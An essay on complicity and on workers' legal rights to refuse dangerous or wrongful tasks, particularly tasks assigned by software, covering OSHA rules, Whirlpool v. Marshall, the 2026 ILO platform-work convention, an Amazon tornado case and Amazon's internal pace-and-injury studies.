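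### Taking part in someone else's wrong

A task can be legal and still contribute to something terrible. Philosophers call this complicity, and they disagree about how much a person has to know, intend or contribute before she shares the blame.

Christopher Kutz has one of the strictest accounts of complicity. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that people who intentionally participate in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. If he's right, a worker can't excuse herself by saying that the software would have passed the task to somebody else, even if it would have.

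Kutz also considers people who say they only did their own part. An engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe his company also uses them in land mines. Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and that will probably end up in weapons. Kutz holds both accountable. He thinks Miriam can't make sense of her daily work without reference to the funder's goal, so "I only work in the lab" is not a believable account of her intentions.

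Pauer-Studer replies that some people deceive themselves in this way easily. She would ask whether a worker's description of her role is coherent given what the organisation does, however comfortable the worker feels with it. Lawson (2013) extends Kutz's principle differently, arguing that people deserve blame for collective harms they knowingly participate in. This version seems better suited to piecework, where a worker may dislike the client's aim but carry on because she needs the money.

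*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree. According to a summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a worker is complicit only if she contributed to a wrong and knew both that she was contributing and that it was wrong. If she didn't act voluntarily, she is complicit but bears no blame. Otherwise her blame depends on how much she contributed, how freely she acted and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose, and it is greatest for a willing volunteer whose help was essential.

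A graded account is more useful for deciding when to refuse, because most workers contribute a little, under some pressure, to aims they don't particularly share. It has a gap, at least in this short form, because someone who carefully avoids finding out what she is contributing to would seem to escape all blame.

Owens and Kutz can disagree about whether an employee is responsible for what she does under orders. Owens says she can pass responsibility to the employer when she obeys a binding order, even one she knows to be mistaken, while Kutz says that taking part makes her accountable. Their views differ less as the wrong gets worse, since Owens doesn't claim that extremely immoral orders bind. The disagreement matters less for contractors, who have no duty to obey and so can't pass responsibility to the client. Because they are free to turn a job down, having been told to do it is also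 a poor excuse.

### A driver, an image labeller and a courier

A lorry driver in the European Union may normally drive for nine hours a day, or ten hours on up to two days a week. Suppose it's Thursday and a driver has already used both of her ten-hour days. She has driven for eight hours and twenty minutes, and her device shows two more stops that need another seventy minutes of driving. The planner used a ten-hour limit. Finishing the route would bring her to nine and a half hours, which is illegal for her but would be legal for a colleague who still had a ten-hour day left.

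She should refuse the last part because she has better information than the planner, tired driving endangers strangers as well as her, and she would be committing the offence herself rather than helping with someone else's. She needn't abandon the lorry on a motorway, since European rules let a driver go over the limit as far as necessary to reach a suitable stopping place, if it's safe to do so. She can tell the dispatcher how many minutes she has left and let the company decide which stop to drop. In some countries, laws specific to truck drivers protect them if they refuse to drive unlawfully.

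The image labeller is a freelancer who draws boxes around vehicles in aerial photographs for a few pence each. The client has described the project as mapping, but the pictures will train software for a military customer. As long as she has no reason to suspect this, she isn't complicit. The client has still wronged her, because it deceived her about the work she was choosing, and Owens counts freedom from deception among the conditions of a free choice.

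After some weeks she notices that nearly all the vehicles are armoured, and another freelancer says a defence firm is paying. She is now roughly in the position of Kutz's engineer. Whether she ought to stop depends on whether the use is wrong, and it isn't obviously wrong just because it's military. Someone who supports her country's defence might carry on with a clear conscience, while a pacifist would be in Miriam's position. Raz allows that in some matters it's more important for people to act on their own judgement than to get the best answer, and whether to help make weapons is plausibly one of them.

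If she stops, the only promise she breaks is to finish the batch she has accepted, and if her suspicion is mistaken, stopping would do the client very little harm. She probably has no legal remedy if the client then stops giving her work, since she is a contractor and the work is lawful.

The courier's case is more urgent. She accepts an ordinary delivery, and a man outside a station hands her a taped box. He won't say what's in it, offers her £50 in cash to keep the job secret, and says the address in the app is wrong. She would normally owe the delivery because she accepted the job. But she agreed to carry lawful goods, and she now has good reason to doubt that the contents are lawful.

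The courier could be wrong, so the basis for her suspicion matters. The cash, the secrecy and the changed address are all things the sender did. A foreign name on the label or a poor neighbourhood would be almost no evidence of wrongdoing, and couriers who refused on those grounds would mostly be denying deliveries to innocent people.

Choosing not to think about it doesn't protect the courier. The US Supreme Court said in 2011 that people are wilfully blind if they believe something is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, and American criminal law generally treats wilful blindness as knowledge. She shouldn't open the box, though, since that could be dangerous or illegal. She should decline to take it or, if she already has it, stop and contact the platform's safety line, and call the police if she thinks anyone is at risk. She learns nothing new about the box from an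 automated chat message instructing her to continue, because the chat program has no better information about it than she does.

Asking whether a task is legal can get a worker fired. In *Johnston v. Del Mar Distributing*, a Texas case from 1989, an employer told Nancy Johnston to ship a semi-automatic weapon in a package labelled as fishing gear. She asked the federal firearms agency whether this was legal, and the company fired her a few days later. An appeals court let her sue, reasoning that people can hardly refuse illegal acts if employers may fire them for finding out which acts are illegal. Other Texas courts have since read the exception more narrowly.

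### Workers who see only a fragment

Employers divide up work for ordinary reasons. Someone who makes door handles doesn't need to know which car they'll go on, and a labeller who had to research every client would be doing hours of unpaid work to earn a few pounds. It would be unreasonable to expect workers to investigate every task, but it's more reasonable to expect them to notice warning signs in the task itself, and to ask about them when the signs are strong or the possible harm is great. A faint suspicion that a batch of photographs will help someone choose people to attack is probably worth an email, while an equally faint suspicion that they'll help sell trainers isn't.

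A worker can usefully ask who the final client is, what the client will do with the result, and whether people on the project may discuss it with each other. Companies keep innocent product plans secret too, so a refusal to answer doesn't prove wrongdoing. The refusal is stronger evidence if the stated purpose doesn't fit the work, as with a mapping project that doesn't cover roads.

The answer should come from a named person where possible, because a language-model agent may have only part of the plan. Workers can also compare notes, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. For example, a labeller who sees vehicles and another who sees buildings at night can each tell little about the plan until they talk.

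Most of the burden ought to fall on whoever divided the job, since they can explain its purpose in a sentence and the worker may never be able to work it out. If a client hides a harmful purpose well enough, the client is to blame for the harm, and the workers who unknowingly helped aren't complicit. A labeller who has asked twice, received only a vague reply and seen no other sign of trouble has done about as much as anyone could expect, and can continue the work.

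## The legal right to refuse dangerous work

American employees have no general right to walk off a job because they think it's unsafe. The Department of Labor's regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, treats most hazards as problems that can be fixed without stopping work. The worker reports the hazard, and the employer normally fixes it. If the employer doesn't, the worker can request a government inspection. The employer may usually discipline a worker who stops work in the meantime.

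Paragraph (b)(2) of the regulation makes an exception for emergencies. The department based it on section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which forbids employers to punish employees for using their rights under the Act. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that inspects workplaces, investigates complaints of punishment. The head of its whistleblower directorate, Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, lists five conditions, and a refusal must meet all of them:

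1. The worker refuses in good faith, because she honestly believes the task is dangerous.
2. She has a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, meaning that a reasonable person in her position would also think the danger real.
3. She has no reasonable alternative, such as a different task or an easy way to do the same one safely.
4. The danger is too urgent to leave time for an inspection.
5. Where possible, she has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer hasn't done so.

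The regulation covers danger to the person who refuses, but not to other people. Garrahan describes a worker who refused to operate a large machine with many blind spots unless somebody kept pedestrians and colleagues out of its way. OSHA dismissed the complaint because the worker had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury.

OSHA's guidance is inconsistent about whether the danger must be imminent. Its advice page, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, says workers must genuinely believe an imminent danger exists, meaning a threat of death or serious injury so near that an ordinary complaint would come too late. Garrahan's checklist for investigators says the risk needn't be imminent. The difference is probably small in practice, because the condition about inspections already excludes most dangers that leave time to complain. It also tends to exclude injuries that build up over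 months, such as a picker's worn shoulder.

### Whirlpool v. Marshall

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the emergency exception in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), a case from a household-appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. Conveyors carried parts overhead, and the company had hung a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch anything that fell. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week clearing fallen parts from the screen and replacing the paper that caught dripping grease. They could usually stand on the iron frames that held the mesh, but sometimes had to step on the mesh itself.

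Several Whirlpool workers had fallen partly through the wire mesh, and one had dropped all the way to the floor and survived. Some of the maintenance staff complained to their foremen, and in 1973 the company began to install heavier wire. On 28 June 1974, a worker fell to his death through a section the company hadn't yet replaced. Whirlpool then made some repairs and banned maintenance staff from standing on the mesh or the frames. They had to retrieve the parts with hooks from raised mobile platforms.

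On 7 July two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, told the maintenance superintendent that the screen was still unsafe. He disagreed, but let them inspect it with their foreman and point out the places that needed repair. They weren't satisfied with the company's response, and two days later they asked the plant's safety director how to contact the local OSHA office. He told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, then gave them the contact details. Deemer called OSHA the same day.

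The next night their foreman walked on some of the frames and ordered the two men onto a section of the old mesh, apparently against the company's ban. They refused. The company made them clock out, did not pay them for the remaining six hours of the shift, and put written reprimands in their files. Both men returned to work the following day.

The Secretary of Labor sued Whirlpool. The trial court found that the men's fear was genuine, the danger was real and they had no reasonable alternative, but it ruled the regulation invalid because it conflicted with the Act. An appeals court held that the regulation was valid, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed in February 1980. Justice Stewart reasoned that Congress had passed the Act to prevent deaths, so it would be strange to read it as forbidding people to leave a place they reasonably thought could kill them.

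Whirlpool's main argument was that Congress had considered a "strike with pay" clause and dropped it. Stewart answered that the clause dealt with toxic substances and applied only after a 60-day delay, so dropping it didn't mean Congress had rejected a right to refuse work in an emergency. He thought Congress had mostly been troubled by making employers pay people who weren't working.

The right the men won is narrow. The regulation doesn't require employers to pay workers for the hours they don't work because of a refusal. The justices held that the reprimands were clearly discrimination, but left the question of the six hours' pay to the trial court. A worker who refuses also can't order the employer to mend the screen or clear other people from the area, so she has no stop-work authority, the power to halt a task for everyone until somebody has checked it. The employer may also discipline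 or dismiss her if a court later decides that she acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

The enforcement case against Whirlpool suggests why workers needed an exception. OSHA cited the company over the fatal fall and proposed a $600 penalty. Nearly five years after the accident, a review commission upheld the citation and gave Whirlpool another six months to correct the hazard.

Employees who refuse dangerous work together have a separate protection, because federal labour law protects strikes over safety. The strikers don't have to show that walking out was reasonable, under a 1962 ruling about machinists who left a freezing workshop. A union contract that bans strikes can remove this right, except where conditions are abnormally dangerous. A warehouse crew can use the right much more easily than drivers who work alone.

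### When the order comes from software

Deemer and Cornwell had three days to argue with a superintendent, a safety director and a foreman. A worker who gets her tasks from software may have only a few seconds to object, and only through a screen, which affects how she can meet each of the five conditions.

A worker's records can help or hurt her when she has to show good faith. If a picker refuses to enter an aisle ten minutes after her supervisor has warned her about her work rate, the employer may suspect that she wanted a rest. A message naming the hazard ("the rack in aisle 14 is leaning"), sent when she refuses, is much better evidence than an explanation given a week later.

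Whether her fear was reasonable depends on what she could see and know when she refused. A scanner can't detect a leaning rack, so being sent to the aisle isn't evidence that the aisle is safe. Reasonableness is harder to judge when the software has information that a worker lacks. A driver might come to a flooded road, for example, and the route planner might show that six other vans have crossed it in the past ten minutes. A reasonable person would take that into account, but might still turn back if the water was rising.

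Many delivery apps let a driver mark a parcel as undeliverable and go on to the next stop. This is probably a reasonable alternative to abandoning the whole route, and a driver who ignored it would weaken her claim. It's less clearly reasonable if she knows from experience that using the option means she won't get work the next day.

The urgency condition is easy to meet the first time software assigns a dangerous task and gets harder to meet with each repetition. Garrahan criticises investigators for dismissing complaints because the worker hadn't called OSHA. In one of the cases, an employer fired a labourer about ten minutes after he refused to drive a forklift that he said he had never been trained to use. Nobody could have inspected the forklift in that time, and the investigators should have checked whether he had time to call. But if a planner sends a driver to the same collapsing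 porch every Tuesday, she has a week between visits. If she has never reported the porch, her third refusal may well be unprotected even though the porch is no safer. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* adds that a worker can also meet this condition if an inspection has already taken place.

A request for correction has to go to the employer, which isn't always the company whose software gave the order. A picker can tell her floor supervisor. A van driver who works for a subcontractor should tell the dispatcher, even if only the client can change the route. If an automated chat is the only channel, the worker should use it and keep a screenshot. The regulation dates from 1973 and doesn't mention automated replies, but an employer that gives its orders through an app would have difficulty arguing that it never received a complaint sent through the same app. If nobody can answer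 before the worker has to act, she ought to be excused from waiting, because the regulation requires a request only "where possible".

Asking also helps because the law protects a safety complaint separately from a refusal. Garrahan describes a labourer who got infections in both hands after a staffing agency sent him to handle solid waste with what he said was the wrong protective equipment. He complained, complained again when the agency sent him back, and lost his job for insubordination. His refusal probably failed the test, but Garrahan thought OSHA had been wrong to dismiss the case without considering his complaints.

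OSHA advises workers to say that they won't do the task until the employer corrects the hazard, and then to stay at the worksite until the employer orders them to leave. For a driver, the nearest equivalent to staying at the worksite is probably staying logged in and reachable, since logging off can look like quitting. A worker has 30 days to complain to OSHA if the employer retaliates.

Even specialists find the test difficult. OSHA closed 165 complaints in the 2014 financial year because it judged the refusal unprotected, and 138 the year after. These were between 3% and 4% of the section 11(c) complaints it closed without a full investigation. In 2014, the department's review bodies discussed a possible misuse of the test in about 22% of their cases. Those bodies presumably see the hardest cases, so the overall error rate is likely to be lower. Still, a courier with a thirty-second countdown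 has to judge the same five conditions with no training. If she is an independent contractor, section 11(c) does not protect her, because it covers only employees.

### The truck drivers' rule

Truck drivers have a stronger right under the Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA). A driver may refuse to operate a commercial vehicle if doing so would break a federal safety rule, or if she reasonably fears that the vehicle's condition could seriously injure her or the public. She must have asked the employer to correct the problem, but doesn't have to show there was no time for an inspection. According to OSHA's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, the law can protect her even if the vehicle turns out to have been safe.

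An archived OSHA factsheet says the rule also covers independent contractors while they are personally driving, and lists cuts in pay or hours among the forms of retaliation. Drivers have 180 days to complain. The federal safety rules they can rely on forbid driving while too tired or ill to do it safely, and require drivers to stop when the weather becomes dangerous enough. If a route planner assigns a route that a driver could finish only by driving while exhausted, she can cite a specific rule and doesn't have to prove that she would have crashed.

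But the vehicle must generally have a rated weight of at least 10,001 pounds, unless it carries many passengers or hazardous materials. Many delivery vans and all bicycles are lighter than that. On the same icy street, the driver of a large truck may therefore have a clear right to stop while a courier on a bike has none. The greater danger that truck drivers pose to other people justifies a special rule for them, but it doesn't explain why the courier should have so little protection for her own life.

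### Broader rights elsewhere

Laws outside the United States often cover more people or set fewer conditions. The table compares several of them with the American rules. Two come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate treaties on working conditions.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Danger required | What the worker must do |
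|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 11(c) | Employees | Death or serious injury, with no time for an inspection | Ask the employer for a correction, where possible |
| US, STAA | Commercial drivers, including contractors at the wheel | Breach of a federal safety rule, or serious injury to the driver or the public | Ask the employer for a correction |
| ILO Convention 155 (1981) | Employed people | Imminent and serious danger to life or health | Report it to the supervisor |
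| EU Directive 89/391 (1989) | Employed people, except domestic servants | Serious, imminent and unavoidable danger | No set step |
| Britain since 2021 | Employees and "workers" | Danger that the person reasonably believes is serious and imminent | No set step |
| Ontario | Most people paid for their work | Likely danger to the worker or a colleague | Report it and wait nearby during the investigation |
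| ILO Convention 193 (2026) | Platform workers of any status | Imminent and serious danger to life or health | Tell the platform without delay |

Convention 155 protects a worker who leaves a dangerous situation from "undue consequences" and bars the employer from sending her back while the danger continues. It leaves the details to national law and practice. In 2022 the ILO made it one of its fundamental conventions, so member states are supposed to respect its principles even if they haven't ratified it.

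The EU directive requires employers to make sure that workers in serious and imminent danger can take appropriate steps themselves when they can't contact the superior responsible. The drafters presumably had an absent foreman in mind, but the provision suits work directed by software unusually well, because a driver who gets only automatic replies is in much the same position. Her employer may not put her at a disadvantage for taking such steps, unless she was careless or negligent. She would normally rely on the national law that implements the directive, not on the directive itself.

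The most important British case on refusal by gig workers arose from the government's failure to implement the EU directive on workplace safety properly. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB), which represents couriers and private-hire drivers, sued the government during the COVID-19 pandemic. British law protected employees who left work because of serious and imminent danger, but not "workers", a middle category of people who do a job personally for a business without an employee's full rights. In November 2020 the High Court ruled that the directive's protection covered both groups. The government changed the law, and since 31 May 2021 workers have been able to bring a claim if an employer penalises them in any way for leaving a dangerous place or taking appropriate steps to protect themselves or others.

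The ruling didn't help everyone who finds work through an app. Uber's drivers benefit because the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that they are workers. Deliveroo's riders probably don't, because they may send someone else to make a delivery. In 2023 the same court relied heavily on that freedom when it held that the riders had no employment relationship with the company for the purpose of collective bargaining. A rider who has never used a substitute may still lose the right to refuse to ride on an icy hill because her contract allows substitutes.

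Ontario, Canada, has a two-stage procedure. A worker who believes that equipment, workplace conditions or the threat of violence is likely to endanger her or a colleague reports it to her supervisor or employer. The employer must investigate immediately, with the worker and a safety representative present. During this first stage, she stays somewhere safe nearby, and the province treats her as still at work and entitled to pay. If she has reasonable grounds to think the danger remains, she can keep refusing, and the employer must call a government inspector, who gives a written decision. Police officers, firefighters and hospital staff, among others, can't refuse work when the danger is a normal part of the job or when refusing would leave someone else in danger.

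Ontario's procedure spares workers much of the guesswork in the American test. A worker needs only a reason to believe the work is dangerous to start the process, and an official settles the matter during that process instead of a judge years later. While the inspector is investigating, the employer may not give the task to another worker without telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it, in front of a safety representative or another suitable witness. Under such a procedure, the tenth courier sent to the unlit staircase would have been told about it.

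A dispatch program that offers a refused job to the next person within seconds can't easily comply with a rule like that. It would have to hold the job and pass on the warning, and somebody would have to find a witness. The procedure works best in a factory, where the machine will still be there when the inspector arrives. For a single meal delivery, the platform would probably do better to cancel the order and investigate the address.

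### Convention 193 and platform workers

On 12 June 2026 the ILO adopted its first treaty devoted to platform work. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported 406 votes in favour, 8 against and 36 abstentions. There were more votes than countries because governments, employers and unions each send voting delegates. The United States and New Zealand voted against, and Britain abstained.

Article 5 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments that ratify it to take appropriate measures to give platform workers the right to leave a dangerous situation "without suffering undue consequences". The worker must reasonably believe that the situation presents an imminent and serious danger to life or health, and must tell the platform without delay. Unlike an American employee, she doesn't have to ask for a correction first or consider whether an inspector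 could come in time.

The wording closely follows Convention 155, but Convention 193 applies to platform workers whatever their employment status. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) considers this a major advance because international safety law has sometimes been tied more closely to employment. De Stefano's examples include a rider who stops in severe weather, an exhausted driver who logs off and a cleaner who won't enter an unsafe home.

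De Stefano also thinks an online worker should be able to stop looking at harmful content. The text supports this less clearly, because the serious psychological harm a content moderator can suffer often accumulates over many images, and a court might not accept that the next image presents an imminent danger. De Stefano discloses having advised the workers' side during the negotiations, and naturally favours generous readings.

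Governments have a fair amount of freedom in how they apply the treaty. "Appropriate measures" can differ for employees and contractors, although De Stefano argues that a government can't use the phrase to make the right useless in practice. After consulting employers and unions, a government may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if applying the treaty to them would cause serious special problems. The ILO planned to adopt a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance at the same conference, but ran out of time.

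The treaty will come into force twelve months after two countries register their ratifications, and then only for countries that have ratified. None appears to have done so yet, so the treaty is unlikely to bind any country before the end of 2027. In September 2026 union leaders in Mauritius were still pressing their labour minister to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*, a report by an international federation of building workers' unions. In Argentina, whose government abstained, the deputies Paulón and Farías have introduced a bill to approve the treaty.

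### Whether a lower ranking counts as retaliation

A worker can lose work for refusing a task even if the platform does not dismiss her. If a courier refuses a delivery on a flooded street, the platform's software may immediately lower her acceptance rate, then offer her fewer jobs the next day. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to punish her or even knowing that she refused.

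In *Whirlpool*, the justices wrote that an employer discriminates only when it treats an employee less favourably than others in a similar situation. A company could argue that its software treats a worker who refuses a dangerous task like everyone else, because it lowers any worker's score for an unfinished task, whatever the reason. On that view, the lower score, like the six hours' lost pay, results from not doing the work.

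A score, at least one that affects future work, is better compared to the reprimands in Deemer's and Cornwell's files. A reprimand stays on the record and counts against the worker later, and the justices had no doubt that it was discrimination. If penalising every refusal equally were enough to avoid liability, an employer could lawfully penalise employees each time they used their right to refuse.

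A worker may find it harder to prove why she was penalized than to prove that she was harmed. Under section 11(c), an employee must show that the employer acted because of her protected refusal, and a program that records only "not completed" leaves little evidence of that. She can improve her position by telling a person why she refused and asking for the score to be corrected, because a company that then leaves the score unchanged does so knowing her reason. British workers can prove harm more easily, since "any detriment" is broad enough to include a lower ranking, but they too must connect the detriment to the refusal.

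De Stefano reads Article 5 of Convention 193 as protecting workers from penalties that a platform imposes through automated systems. This seems right, because "undue consequences" covers more than dismissal, and a platform chooses what its software does after a refusal. Some consequences could still be justified. For example, a courier who leaves a meal undelivered because of a storm may have no claim to the full fee, but it's hard to see why she should also get worse offers afterwards.

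De Stefano's reading of Article 17 is bolder. The article requires governments to prohibit the suspension or deactivation of a platform worker's account on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, and doesn't mention rankings. De Stefano argues that "suspension" can include algorithmic downgrading and blocking access to tasks, because these suspend the account's normal functioning. A platform would reply that an account with fewer offers is still open. According to De Stefano, the two sides' negotiators agreed on this article behind closed doors, so courts will have little drafting history to settle the point. A courier would do better to rely on Article 5, and to use the treaty's separate right to a written explanation to find out why her offers fell.

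### A delivery driver in a tornado warning

On the evening of 10 December 2021, as tornadoes crossed the region, a woman was delivering Amazon parcels for a contractor about 30 miles from the company's buildings in Edwardsville, Illinois. A human dispatcher, not software, was giving her instructions. Bloomberg News' *Amazon driver texts reveal chaos as Illinois tornado bore down* (2021) includes the messages between them.

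At 7:08 pm she reported warnings on the radio. The dispatcher told her to keep driving, because the contractor couldn't call people back unless Amazon said so. At 7:40 she wrote that tornado alarms were going off around her, and the dispatcher again told her to keep delivering. She proposed returning to base for her own safety, because only locked buildings were around her, the radar showed the worst of the storm reaching her in 30 minutes, and she didn't want the van to become a casket. The dispatcher replied that if she returned, the contractor would treat it as refusing the route and she would have no job by morning.

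The dispatcher later passed on an instruction from Amazon to shelter in place, and added that the wind had broken a door at the base. At 8:28 a tornado touched down near the Amazon warehouse across the highway from the driver's base, and six people died at the warehouse. The driver survived. Amazon said afterwards that the dispatcher should have told her to seek shelter as soon as she reported the sirens, and should never have threatened her job.

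Section 11(c) covered her if she was an employee of the contractor, as such drivers typically are. If she had refused to keep delivering at 7:40, she would very probably have met all five conditions. Her messages show real fear, and the sirens and radar would have alarmed any reasonable person. Nobody offered her other work or a safer way to finish the route. The storm was half an hour away, which left no time for an OSHA inspection, and she had reported the danger twice without getting it corrected.

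The driver could hardly have asked OSHA to inspect a street in advance, because she couldn't have known from a regional forecast which one would be dangerous. The contractor might still have argued that she had plenty of notice, since the National Weather Service had warned the area 36 hours earlier, according to a letter to Amazon from members of Congress on a U.S. House of Representatives website.

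Her plan to drive back is harder to defend than a decision to stop. Driving back could have taken her through the storm, and the base turned out to be no safer. OSHA recommends sheltering in a basement or a sturdy building, or staying in the vehicle if debris is flying. A court might therefore decide that sheltering nearby was a reasonable alternative to returning. She could answer that at 7:40 the dispatcher was still telling her to deliver, and that every building she could see was locked. A court would have to judge her by what she knew then, and she didn't know about the broken door.

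The STAA probably wouldn't have helped her unless she was driving one of the heavier vans. If she was, the federal rule requiring drivers to stop in dangerous weather would have given her a simpler case.

The ILO test can only be applied hypothetically, because Convention 193 didn't exist in 2021 and the United States has voted against it. It's debatable whether a contractor's employee on an Amazon route counts as a platform worker, although the treaty does cover people who work through intermediaries. If she qualified, she would only need to reasonably believe that her life was in imminent and serious danger, and to tell the platform promptly. She had reason to believe this by 7:40 at the latest. She texted the contractor, not Amazon, but the treaty requires governments to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, and any sensible division would let a driver report danger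 to her own dispatcher. Losing her job the next morning would clearly have been an undue consequence.

A dispatch program connected to official weather warnings could have sent every van in the affected area an order to stop at 7:08 that evening, without waiting for a call from Amazon. Without that connection, the driver would have had a list of stops, a chat window and perhaps a lower score the next day. She would have had the same legal right to stop, but far weaker evidence of retaliation than a written threat from her dispatcher.

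## Work rates that injure slowly

The driver in the tornado could point to the sirens, but a picker whose shoulder is wearing out has no single event to show that she is in danger. Each item on her scanner is safe to lift, and the thousandth weighs no more than the first, so she can't honestly say that lifting any one of them would hurt her. Yet she may need surgery after lifting them all, five days a week for a year.

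A right to refuse imminent danger is close to useless against a fast work rate, because the harm builds up gradually. An internal Amazon study, which a US Senate committee obtained, estimated that every extra 100 items in a shift raise a picker's risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, so one more item adds less than a hundredth of 1%. Similarly, a single skipped break or hot afternoon rarely does lasting harm, but a season of them can.

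Her real objection is to the work rate, and she needs evidence about the effects of pace that one worker seldom has.

### Amazon's studies of speed and injury

Most of the public evidence comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on Amazon by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee under Senator Bernie Sanders. During the 18-month inquiry, nearly 500 workers sent in their stories and the staff carried out 135 interviews. Amazon replied that 135 people were a tiny fraction of its more than 800,000 US employees and that the outcome was decided before the inquiry began. The interviews are a poor basis for estimating how common any problem is, because people who write to a Senate inquiry about their injuries aren't a cross-section of the workforce. That limitation doesn't affect Amazon's internal studies, which are the most valuable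 part of the report.

The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouse employers of more than 1,000 people. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of pace, because companies differ in too many other ways. The kind of injury is more suggestive, since musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, joints and the like) made up 57% of Amazon's recorded injuries in 2023, up from 45% in 2021.

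Amazon started Project Soteria in 2020, after its injury rate fell 40% below the 2019 level early in the pandemic. The team studied 42 variables over 28 weeks of work by about 423,000 employees. It credited part of the fall to a temporary pause on disciplining people for slowness and a temporary offer of unlimited unpaid time off. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning about speed. Every 15 hours of extra flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of reporting an injury. The team asked to keep the pause on discipline, but senior leaders refused and asked for ideas that wouldn't hurt productivity.

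The finding about warnings is hard to interpret. The team attributed it to stress and the fear of dismissal, and workers told the committee that this fear made them rush. But a worker with a sore back may also slow down, get a warning for it and report the injury a week later. The pandemic also changed order volumes and staffing during the same period, and it's hard to be sure that a statistical model has separated these effects.

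In 2022 a second Amazon team, Core AI, reviewed Soteria's work and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In its data, workers averaging 250 units an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those averaging 100. It suggested that slower workers might already be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Core AI acknowledged two serious gaps. It didn't know how fast people were expected to work, and it couldn't follow the same person from one day to the next, so someone who was already hurt would count as both slow and injured. One worker told the committee that he used to make 212 picks an hour and, months after a shoulder injury, could manage 55.

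I don't think the two results conflict as much as they seem to.

Core AI compared fast workers with slow ones, but a dispute about a work rate depends on what happens to the same worker when the software raises her required rate, which neither team measured directly.

In a trial at a warehouse in Washington State in spring 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and their musculoskeletal injuries fell by half. Their picking rate dropped at first from 300 an hour to 260, but ended up higher than when the trial began. But a three-month trial at one site can easily produce a lucky result, and rotation changes which muscles workers use as well as how often they use them.

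Another study, Project Elderwand, concluded that a picker at a robotic warehouse should make no more than 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, to protect the lower back. The average was 2,398, and some sites went above 3,000. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the project estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. That figure looks too high. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is itself a 19.1% cut, so the estimate seems to be based on the assumption that injuries fall in proportion to picks. The project's other figure, a 0.7% to 0.9% change in risk per 100 items, implies a reduction of only 3% or 4%.

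Amazon says it tested forced breaks as part of Elderwand and found them ineffective. But the trial was meant to look for disruption to operations and, according to the project's own plan, was too small to show an effect on injuries.

Amazon argues more broadly that its deliveries got faster between 2019 and 2023 while its recorded injury rate fell by 28%. It attributes the faster deliveries to moving products closer to customers and removing steps, not to pushing people harder. If so, the trend is little evidence of what happens when people have to work faster.

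The company's best evidence is a court case in which a judge threw out the Washington labour department's citations against it for unsafe conditions. After six weeks of testimony, the judge ruled that the department hadn't shown the pace to be hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal, and in late 2024 the state was planning to challenge it again. The ruling doesn't establish that the pace was safe. Still, if a state agency couldn't prove a hazard in six weeks, a picker who has just refused to go faster has very little chance of proving one.

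There is little dispute that repetition can injure people. Amazon's own ergonomics policy rates musculoskeletal disorders as "very likely" when someone repeats a movement often and for much of a shift. The amount of harm a particular work rate causes is far less certain.

### A rate that leaves no time for the stool

Even without injury statistics, a worker can sometimes show that a rate is unreasonable by adding up the time. A hypothetical picker works a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, and the system demands 300 items an hour, or 2,700 over the nine working hours. She needs 30 minutes for the toilet, water and the walk to both, which leaves 510 minutes for picking.

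Most items take her 11 seconds. One in ten is on a high shelf and takes 26 seconds if she fetches a step stool, as her training requires. Her average is then 12.5 seconds.

| | With the stool | Without the stool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per item | 12.5 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Items in 510 minutes | 2,448 | 2,781 |
| Items per working hour | 272 | 309 |
| Demanded rate | 300 | 300 |

She can meet the rate only if she stops using the stool. If she skipped water and toilet breaks instead, she would reach only 288 an hour. Nobody has told her to reach above her head, and the company can cite a policy against it.

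Workers described much the same choice to the Senate HELP Committee. Several said they skipped step stools to keep up, or lifted heavy boxes alone because a colleague who helped would lose time too.

### Warehouse quota laws

California passed the first state law on the problem, AB 701, in 2021. Engadget's *Senate probe* traces the law to Amazon workers' accounts of skipping bathroom breaks and risking injury to keep their output up. It covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of any quota that applies to her and of what could happen if she misses it.

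The law also bars employers from requiring a worker to meet a quota that prevents her from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or complying with health and safety law. They can't punish her for missing a quota that rules out breaks or safe work, or one they never disclosed. If she suspects a violation, she can ask for her own speed data for the past 90 days. If her employer punishes her within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

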